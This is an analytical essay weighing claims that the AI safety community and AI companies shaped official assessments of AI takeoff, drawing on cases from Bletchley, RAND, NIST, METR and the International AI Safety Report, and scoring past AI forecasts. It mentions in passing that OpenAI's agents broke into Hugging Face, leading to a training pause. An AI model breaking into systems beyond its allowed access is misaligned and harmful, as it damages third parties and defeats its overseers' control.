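The accusation of capture is that an outside group has gained enough influence over a public body for the body's output to serve the group's views or interests. The group here is the safety community, meaning the researchers, think tanks and funders organised around severe risks from advanced AI. Many of them have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reason to find ways to help others as much as possible. Much of their money comes from Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November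 2025, whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### The accusation from 2023 to 2025

In autumn 2023 The Citizens, a British journalism non-profit, examined the people around the Frontier AI Taskforce, which was preparing the Bletchley summit and later became the AI Security Institute. One was Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who defined slow takeoff by economic growth. He had worked at OpenAI until 2021. In 2017 he was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million that year. Another was David Krueger, one of two expert researchers on the Taskforce's list, who had received about $2.3 million from EA funders.

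The Citizens also listed ties to companies. DeepMind's co-founders had invested in the firm of Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit. Google had given about $10 million to Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal. The Citizens concluded that Big Tech and effective altruism together explained why the summit would discuss distant catastrophes instead of biased algorithms and disinformation. But money from Google doesn't show that effective altruists had captured anything, so about half of the evidence concerns company influence instead.

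Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* also published the findings. The Taskforce had said that appointments would follow the science ministry's normal conflict-of-interest policy, but the ministry did not answer when Byline Times asked what this meant in practice. By December 2023, the magazine Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* had concluded that the "weirdos have captured Westminster."

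The American version of the capture claim began with staffing. Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune, cites an October 2023 Politico report that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places such fellows for one or two years, got its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

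The most detailed allegation concerns the role of RAND, a large American think tank, in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Senator Ted Cruz made it in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section requiring companies to report on training and safety tests. He added that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress that September. He also pointed out that Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI.

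Cruz weakened his case by wrongly calling Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, had already commented on RAND's part in Biden's executive order in December 2023, nine months before the letter. He said that RAND exists to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023).

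In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported anger at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, over plans to bring Christiano into its new AI Safety Institute. According to two anonymous sources, staff feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and some had threatened to resign. Christiano got the post in April, and the announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, called the new leaders "the best in their fields". An opinion piece in The Daily Beast had already presented the NIST dispute, RAND's role and the State Department's Gladstone report as parts of one story of growing effective altruist influence.

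In May 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser, said it was legitimate to worry that AI might grow beyond human control, but that people were exaggerating such concerns far beyond the evidence and had an "agenda". In October he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account on a partisan site. Sacks was alleging that Anthropic wanted rules its smaller rivals couldn't afford, a strategy a company could try without any effective altruists in government.

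### How the charge changed in 2026

By September 2026 the accusation had moved from government advisers to the organisations that measure AI. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports a post in which Sacks told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that METR was independent, because it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He added that he couldn't see what the companies saw in their laboratories, and that they should slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. So he was disputing the companies' motives and their choice of assessor, and left open whether AI was accelerating.

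The Substack author Kevin Bass alleged a funding link between Anthropic and METR in a post that drew nearly five million views. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, he claimed that Moskovitz owned Anthropic shares, that the shares helped fund his foundations, and that the foundations supported METR, which then reviewed Anthropic. Protos did not check the claim. A 0.8% stake, the upper end of Forbes' estimate, would be worth about $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free.

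In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) found closer personal links. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended.

Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a more careful case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He maps the links between billionaires, AI companies, charities and twelve research groups that want to set standards for independent evaluation. He objects that the same investors fund the companies and the charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move among all three, but he doesn't allege that anyone lied. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspect oil companies. He also quotes METR's own policy, under which the test is whether a reasonable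 outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

One group on his map, the Forecasting Research Institute, supplies forecasts to governments. Page Hedley, one of its co-founders, has worked for OpenAI, Georgetown's CSET and an EA philanthropy. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, an opinionated student paper, says that Coefficient Giving provides most of the institute's funding. The institute and METR ran the pilot study that produced the only odds of acceleration in the second *International AI Safety Report*.

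### Ties, influence and a different text

These articles mostly document ties, such as shared funders, old jobs and marriages. Capture also requires that people with those ties changed what a public body wrote, and that competent people without them, given the same evidence, would have written something different. If nobody changed the text, the ties are only a reason to look more closely. If the safety community supplied a paragraph that any well-informed official would have written anyway, it was an ordinary source.

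The Taskforce's critics showed its ties to the safety community and inferred influence from the summit's agenda. The stories about fellows showed who paid them but did not identify any passage on takeoff that a fellow wrote. NIST staff worried about what Christiano might do in a job he hadn't started.

RAND is the strongest case for capture, because the drafts and the six matching recommendations are decent evidence of influence on an official text. But that text was an executive order, not an assessment, and its reporting rules contained no forecast. An official who thought a fast takeoff unlikely could still have wanted to know what companies were training.

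The Washington Examiner's later investigation, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), illustrates how hard it is to infer influence from funding. It used records released under freedom-of-information law to follow Matheny, CSET's founding director, and Benjamin Buchanan, whom he brought from CSET into the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later supported. He says he followed all the legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner concedes that these links don't prove that donors dictated anyone's opinions, because donors often choose people who already agree with them.

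If donors choose people who already agree with them, their money can affect an assessment without changing anyone's mind, by determining which people with sincere views get jobs in Washington. Finding that effect requires comparing the finished text with what a differently chosen group would have written.

### Counting the writers

The *International AI Safety Report* is the best document to test, because it has a long list of named contributors and discusses acceleration directly. The count in the table uses the affiliation printed beside each name. An organisation is "clearly" part of the safety community if reducing severe risks from advanced AI is its main purpose. It is "doubtful" if that is one purpose among several, or if its purpose is hard to establish.

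| Group | People | Clearly safety community | Doubtful | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1: Bengio (LawZero) | 0 | 0 |
| Lead, chapter and core writers | 9 | 1: Murray (SaferAI) | 1: Fox (KIRA Center) | 7 |
| Writing group | 24 | 4: Davidson and Hadshar (Forethought), Manning (Centre for the Governance of AI), Stix (Apollo Research) | 4: Douglas (Telic Research), Ho (Epoch AI), Moulange (Centre for Long-Term Resilience), Ng (Concordia AI) | 16 |
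| Senior advisers | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

That makes six of the 34 writers, or 11 if every doubtful case is included. Of the 16 in the writing group who work elsewhere, 11 are at universities. None of the 34 lists a frontier AI company as an affiliation.

Some organisations could be counted either way. Epoch AI measures trends in computing power and AI performance, and sceptics of a fast takeoff also use its data. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience works on extreme risks in general, including biological ones. Concordia AI works on AI safety and governance in China, where links to the usual American donors are not much help in classifying organisations.

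Counting only current affiliations also misses past ones. David Duvenaud, listed at the University of Toronto, spent time at Anthropic, and Girish Sastry, listed as independent, used to work at OpenAI. Adding both to the doubtful cases brings the total to 13 of 34. The rule misses ties among senior advisers too, because a professor's listed employer rarely shows which causes they support. Four of the 24 senior advisers (Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang) co-wrote the 2024 *Science* article on extreme AI risks with Bengio.

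The list also includes people who doubt that change will be rapid. Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology" with Arvind Narayanan, is in the writing group. Narayanan is a senior adviser, as is Daron Acemoglu, an economist who expects AI to add only modestly to output over a decade.

So the safety community made up between 18% and 38% of the writers, and it held a larger share of the authority because the Chair has the final decision. The count can't settle whether even 38% is too many, because nobody has a good figure for the community's share of all the people qualified to write such a report. It does rule out the crudest version of the charge, that effective altruists wrote the report by themselves.

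### Does the text read as captured?

The chapter on 2030 mostly leans away from acceleration, the opposite of what we would expect if the safety community had controlled the text. Bengio and colleagues do not rank their paths, their projection of task lengths proved too low, and they leave out the estimates of a software explosion that Davidson and Ho, two of the writers in the table, had helped produce. The September paper, for which some of the same people chose their own co-authors, was far more urgent.

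The modest odds of a threefold acceleration don't fit the charge well either. The two organisations behind the pilot study both feature in the 2026 accusations, and METR picked the experts. If they wanted a frightening number, the study was a chance to produce one. Bengio and colleagues also printed the superforecasters' 8% beside the AI experts' 20%. A critic could fairly object that 20% is high for such an extreme event, and that eight experts chosen by METR were likely to come from its part of the field. That objection doesn't apply to the 8%, which came from generalists.

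Capture might instead work through the supply of evidence. Official writers depend on METR for time horizons and on Epoch for computing trends, so a slant in those measurements would reach the reports even if the writers had no ties of their own. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In the autumn METR concluded that Anthropic's public report understated acceleration. Both findings fit poorly with Bass's story of a watchdog that flatters its funder's investment.

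But those two findings would suit a safety community that wanted AI to look fast and dangerous, so they can't show that it hasn't captured METR. Results that point towards slower progress are better evidence. METR published both the experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down and the November finding that models had designed no useful AI evaluations, though an organisation trying to convince people that a takeoff was coming could have withheld them.

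The best comparison would be a document by people with fewer ties to the safety community, but no document makes for quite a clean comparison. The UN panel's 40 members come from a wider range of countries and fields, and its executive summary contains no scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. This is some evidence that a different group gives that scenario less space. But Bengio co-chairs that panel too, and its mandate covers far more than frontier risks, which leaves less space for any single scenario.

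The US National Science and Technology Council's 2016 report is an older comparison. Safety researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had sent submissions, and the report discussed an intelligence explosion, but the council gave the idea little weight in policy.

On this evidence, the second *International AI Safety Report* shows ties to the safety community and probably some influence from it, but not a takeoff forecast pushed above what the evidence supported.

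### Scarce experts, disclosure and disagreement

Defenders of these appointments reply that few people understand frontier AI. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community had always been small and close-knit, and that former company staff were well placed to judge what models can do. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for tasks Biden's order had given the institute, including work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Horizon's founders wanted to supply technical knowledge the government lacked, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*.

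This is a good defence of hiring any one person, but it works less well for a whole panel, because expertise in AI is not the same as expertise in forecasting takeoff. Economists study how new technology spreads and statisticians study whether a trend will hold, and neither group is especially small or close-knit.

Another common reply is that conflicts of interest are disclosed, but the record is patchy. Open Philanthropy described Christiano's relationships on the page for its 2017 grant to OpenAI, which is how The Citizens could cite them. The British ministry would not explain how it applied its policy. Bak-Coleman objects that declaring a conflict doesn't remove it, and that the public may still not trust the result. He is right about trust, but disclosure is more useful than he allows for a reader who wants to know whether a forecast is too high, because it shows which claims to check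 against someone else's.

People in the safety community also disagree with each other about takeoff, which critics tend to overlook. Christiano argued in 2018 that a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one, though The Daily Beast reports that he thinks there is about an even chance that AI wipes out humanity. Krueger, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas co-wrote a 2025 paper on how people could gradually lose control of their societies without a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Malcolm Murray, the one chapter lead from a safety organisation, told The Guardian that many people were pushing their timelines back. Fear of AI and belief in a fast takeoff often go together, but someone can hold either without the other. Counting worried people therefore overstates how many would want an official report to forecast an intelligence explosion.

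In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi answers Sacks's version of the charge. He argues that if companies were using fear as a marketing strategy, they would not discourage employees from voicing it, and the most worried staff would not keep having to resign to talk. This is a reasonable point about companies, though their leaders could still exaggerate a danger in public while wanting to control how staff describe it.

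### Choosing the subject

Critics can still argue, despite most of these replies, that choosing the topic is itself influence. Political scientists have made this point since at least 1962, when Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people also exercise power by keeping some questions off the agenda. An assessor can weigh all the evidence fairly and still mislead if someone else has decided which subject deserves 200 pages. The Citizens made this kind of complaint in 2023. They objected, without disputing any probability, that the summit would discuss frontier AI while people were already losing out to biased systems.

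The second *International AI Safety Report* is concrete evidence for this argument. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping the first edition's coverage of bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. They justified this focus partly by quoting the Bletchley Declaration, which singled out safety risks at the frontier. The Declaration came out of the summit that the Taskforce prepared with the advisers whom The Citizens had accused. The early choice of subject could therefore shape the later report without anyone distorting a forecast.

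Bengio and colleagues say they made the change after extensive consultation and that the UN panel would cover the wider concerns. They don't list whom they consulted. This division of labour is sensible if officials read both reports, but a minister who reads only the safety report will see AI mainly through its most extreme risks.

Going by the table of contents, the chapter on risks runs to about 51 pages. Loss of control takes up eight of them, about a sixth of the chapter and more than any of the other seven topics. Labour markets get five. This looks like a tilt towards loss of control, and a reader could fairly object to it, but the document is far from being mainly about runaway AI.

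Agenda-setting is also a different error from overstating takeoff. A government report on floods will contain a lot about floods, but its estimate of next year's rainfall can still be right. The emphasis may make ministers think a fast takeoff is likelier than the text suggests, because governments don't usually assemble over 100 experts to discuss a remote possibility. But it can't explain a wrong estimate. Some of the pressure on the agenda also came from events rather than philanthropists, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

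The suspicion will probably grow anyway. Anton Leicht supports more spending on AI safety, but in *The Flood* (July 2026) he wrote that a handful of advocacy groups with a narrow way of thinking dominated the field in Washington. He expected employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich as those companies went public, and many of them to spend the money trying to change policy. He warned that giving it to the same few groups would raise suspicion and invite opposition. Leicht also informally reviewed Bengio and colleagues' report, so its reviewers included at least one person who thought the safety community was too narrow.

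## Officials who repeat company claims

Even without influence from the safety community, officials can overstate takeoff by repeating a chief executive's forecast with a government's authority. Critics have complained of hype or missing evidence in three cases from 2024 and 2025, but only the first closely fits the charge of repeating company claims.

### Human reasoning "already next year"

On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that the EU's next long-term budget should leave more room for surprises, because the EU had committed 90% of the current one in advance (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). AI was one of her examples. When the EU negotiated the current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". Now the Commission expected this "already next year", in 2026.

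She gave no source for either date, so the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked for the records behind the claim. After about three months, the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four experts, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). They were Yoshua Bengio and three chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia.

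On 10 November, 73 scientists from Europe, Britain and North America asked von der Leyen in an open letter to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces the letter's opening. The signatories call the executives' forecasts marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence and formal proof". They asked the Commission to check such claims in future and to get independent scientific advice, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. Within a week the letter had more than 200 signatures.

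The passage names the three executives and leaves out Bengio, who has no AI company's share price to protect, so a reader of the letter would think that the Commission had consulted only people selling AI. But citing him doesn't justify the claim either. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired and Britain published four months before the speech, said that progress in the coming years could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. Von der Leyen could have quoted that range, which would have served her argument about flexibility better than a single year did.

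The Commission did not withdraw the statement. A spokesperson said it was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, and that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. This describes the speech as a whole fairly, but the sentence itself says "we expect", which introduces a forecast. The defence rests on the word "approach", which nobody can test, since AI was also approaching human reasoning in 2015. The 2050 baseline was just as loose, since half the respondents in the survey that American officials cited in 2016 had given general AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040.

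The four names may not have been the real basis for the sentence. The Irish group complained to the European Ombudsman that at least one link in the Commission's reply had come from ChatGPT, as RTÉ also reported. If staff used a chatbot to find sources, they may have been looking for support for a line somebody had already written. The complaint doesn't establish this, but it does make the disclosure weaker evidence of what the speechwriter had read than either side assumed.

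Similar language appears in the Commission's policy documents. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), by Shrishak and Birhane, who both helped write the letter, quotes the Commission's AI Continent plan. In that plan, officials expect the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Shrishak and Birhane connect such claims to public spending, including an EU goal of tripling data-centre capacity in five to seven years. That connection is hard to prove, because demand for existing AI could justify much of the building.

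The critics overreached in another way. According to CADE, the signatories held that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. But METR's time horizons were already doubling every few months, which is relevant data even though it falls well short of justifying "next year".

### A Manhattan Project without a date

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on relations with China. Its November 2024 annual report made 32 recommendations, and the first was about AGI, according to MeriTalk. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also asked for multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for the project's supplies.

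They defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains and that would also surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A system that only equalled humans would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so Congress could not have told when the project had succeeded.

The recommendation rested on little evidence. The annual report runs to 793 pages but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommend building it, and it doesn't estimate when AGI might arrive. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the report gave no evidence for this. Critics also found basic mistakes. The report referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as a closed model when it is a company. One critic compared the affair to the "missile gap" of the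 late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist. Helberg did not answer that critic's request for comment. Two other commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the report with Axios (2025) the following February, and the recommendation had not changed.

Despite the mistakes, a defender can reasonably argue that if AGI is possible soon and a rival would gain enormously from having it first, a government might sensibly prepare even without proof that the rival has started. But that argument needs an estimate of how likely AGI is to arrive soon, and the commissioners never gave one.

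The case fits the accusation only loosely. Helberg was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the military, and AI companies would have received the contracts. Those interests matter, but the commissioners did not repeat a company's forecast, because they published none. They assumed AGI would arrive and went straight to the question of who should own it.

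### Two hundred interviews and a disclaimer

The State Department commissioned its action plan from Gladstone AI in late 2022. VentureBeat says work began in October, a month before ChatGPT came out, while GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* says November and describes Gladstone as a four-person firm founded the year before. The department paid $250,000, according to Krietzberg's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). Gladstone's staff spoke to more than 200 people over more than a year, including executives and researchers at the leading AI companies, cybersecurity specialists and national security officials.

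*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) has a title page dated 26 February 2024, with a disclaimer that the views in it "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State" or of the government. A department official repeated this to CNN when the paper came out in March. The most quoted line was that the most advanced AI systems could, in the worst case, "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species".

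The plan noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Nvidia had all said publicly that AGI could arrive by 2028, although others thought it much further away, as CNN reported. Readers could discount the date because the plan named the companies, but von der Leyen said "we expect" without naming them.

Gladstone also asked technical staff at the leading companies for their private estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone called these figures informal and probably biased, and the staff were anonymous, so nobody else can follow up with them. According to GZERO Media, the interviews were about which risks kept people up at night, a question that will draw out worries from almost anyone. Two hundred such interviews make a good list of dangers, but they can't measure how common a view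 is. The estimates are also about catastrophe, which could come from a system well short of superintelligence.

David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that there was "a lot of hype" in the plan but also "a lot of real-world threats".

The plan is hard to read as a company sales pitch, because Harris and colleagues wanted a new AI agency, emergency safeguards and limits on the computing power that companies could use for training. Their alarm came partly from company staff, but their proposals would have cost the companies money. The disclaimer did more to protect the State Department than to keep readers from being misled. Krietzberg's headline accurately calls the plan a "government-commissioned AI threat report", but many people will take that to mean the government agreed with it.

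### What a fast forecast is worth

A company leader who predicts a fast takeoff can gain in several ways. Investors will pay more for a company that loses money today if they think it will soon automate most office work. A person who claims to be building the most important technology in history gets meetings with presidents. The prediction can also lead to rules that hurt smaller rivals more. A testing requirement that costs every developer $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million. David Sacks has complained that Anthropic used fear to win such rules.

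Officials are badly placed to resist company claims. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, argues that an industry captures its regulators more easily when technology moves fast, when companies know more than officials do and when a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all of these conditions. Officials who recognise their own ignorance look for experts, many of whom work for the companies.

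*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about the United States. The interviewers asked which companies were influencing policy, how they did it, and which outcomes would count as regulatory capture, in which industry bends regulation to serve private interests over the public's. Fifteen of the 17 described companies setting the agenda. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned information management, meaning control over what officials get to know. Seven mentioned capture through status, in which officials defer to people they admire, and seven mentioned influence through the media.

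Information management and status are the two of these channels that could carry a takeoff forecast into an official document. But the experts mostly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. This fits poorly with the theory that companies frighten governments into regulating, because a company that wants weak rules has reason to play down the speed of its progress, at least when it talks to regulators. The interview counts show how many experts named a channel, but not how often companies used it or whether it worked, and the researchers did not ask whether official forecasts were too high.

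An official could ask how likely a chief executive would be to make the same claim if it were false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will automate research within three years. A chief executive who believes it would say so 90% of the time, and one who privately doubts it would still say so 60% of the time. Hearing the claim multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which should raise the official's estimate from 20% to about 27%. If the official hears it from three chief executives and treats them as independent witnesses, the estimate reaches 46%. But they have the same incentives and read the same papers, so most of the increase from 27% to 46% is a mistake. The European Commission's list of three chief executives could lead readers to make the same error.

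Statements deserve more weight when making them could hurt the speaker. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. People who only wanted to raise their share price would be unlikely to sign this. But signing also carried fairly little risk, because the request was conditional and a slowdown that applied to every company would keep the leading companies ahead.

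Some actions by AI companies and their employees cost them money and don't look like marketing. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before his shares had vested, according to NDTV. But the pause was a response to a security failure, and Coxon was protesting the companies' goal, not their timing. Such costly warnings are mostly about danger, so they do little to support the forecasts officials repeat, which are mostly about speed.

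Sceptics inside companies have incentives too. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun criticised Amodei's warnings while LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which competed with Anthropic and had reason to oppose rules based on those warnings. Excluding everyone with a stake in the issue would leave very few sources.

### Companies measure their own automation

Officials are more likely to copy figures on AI research automation than a chief executive's predictions, because the figures look like measurements rather than opinions. The most prominent is Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026. Anthropic chose the definition, held the records and, as it acknowledged in its September post, used its own models to rate the work.

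Even an honest company can get very different figures for AI's share of its work from the same records. Suppose a laboratory has 100 pieces of work, and AI leads 26 that take an hour each while people lead 74 that take eight hours each. AI's share is 26% by number of tasks but about 4% by hours (26 of 618). Both figures are correct, so a company could publish the higher one to impress investors or the lower one to reassure a regulator.

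Other choices are harder to see from outside. Companies have to decide whether to count work that nobody would have done without AI, such as an extra experiment that a researcher ran because it took little effort. Counting it raises AI's share of the work but doesn't show that important research finishes sooner. Companies also have to decide how much human correction turns a task that AI "led" into one that a person led. If an AI model makes that judgement about another version of itself, the two may share blind spots, and an outsider would need the underlying records to find out.

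Company figures can also be too low, as METR found with Anthropic's August report. An official who has only the published number cannot tell whether it is too high or too low.

### Evaluators inside the companies, and reporting by law

One proposed remedy is to embed outside specialists in the companies as evaluators, with access to internal models, records and staff. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. METR's review at Anthropic was already under way.

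That review is the best test of the idea so far, and it worked better than published figures alone would have, because METR could compare internal measures with one another, interview the staff who produced them and contradict the company in public. But METR had to accept Anthropic's redactions, and it worked largely from data that Anthropic had chosen to collect. The arrangement is also voluntary, so a company that disliked a finding could decline to invite the evaluators back. Anyone who shares Sacks's suspicion of METR will want a different evaluator, or several, chosen by someone other than the company.

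The other remedy is to make companies report measures of automation to a government. Chan and colleagues recommend this to fill the gaps they found in existing rules. President Biden's 2023 order, which covered training runs and safety tests, would not have filled them, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, but a company can comply without revealing how much of its research is done by AI. The White House's September accord is voluntary.

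Mandatory reporting would change companies' incentives as well as the information officials have. A chief executive can exaggerate in an interview without penalty, but can be penalised for a false statement to a regulator. Companies would still be measuring themselves, though, and their numbers could still be wrong. If each company kept its own definition, a ministry could publish unchecked figures that weren't comparable, and publication would give them official authority. A useful rule would have to set one definition for every company, require companies to report hours as well as tasks, and let inspectors examine a sample of the records. Companies would object, as Anthropic's McCandlish did over METR's review, that such records help their rivals.

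The European Union has gone furthest towards inspection. In July 2026 it announced a team of 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The team can interview the companies' employees, whereas in 2025 the Commission relied on three chief executives.

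## Whose forecasts have held up so far

People on every side of the takeoff dispute have put dates and numbers on parts of their case, and some of those forecasts have come due. Most forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to measure AI. Company leaders and *AI 2027* predicted how AI would change work and research, and mostly expected those changes too early. Forecasts of takeoff itself can't be scored yet because it hasn't happened, but there is mixed evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

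### Test scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. They answered 172 questions, some about the distant future and some due to resolve within a few years. In the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, researchers scored the first 38 questions to resolve. The table gives the probability each group assigned to each of four AI results that later happened.

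| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters gave these results a 9.7% chance and the experts gave them 24.6%. The results surprised both groups, but the superforecasters much more. In the same tournament, climate experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts better on AI and worse on climate technology.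 Some of their advantage on AI may therefore come from optimism about their own subject, which would weaken the case for trusting specialists over generalists. The two groups were almost equally accurate on questions within the experts' fields.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule did well partly because many of the quantities moved slowly, though the result suggests that an official without a panel of forecasters loses little accuracy by extrapolating. But it is hard to choose which stretch of the trend to extend, as with the seven-month doubling time in the *International AI Safety Report*.

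The institute found no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so the experts' more accurate forecasts on the MATH benchmark are not evidence for their views on catastrophe.

Its newer project, a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, made a similar mistake on programming. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult coding problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost immediately afterward, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

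The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A commenter on the results noted that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the experts had in effect forecast two. If the 15 are a fair sample of hard problems, solving five is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The forecast was too low, but the test is too small to show by how much.

People with more dramatic views of AI made better forecasts. Epoch AI graded a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Critics suspect roughly this group of exaggerating.

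| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is expert level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
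| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

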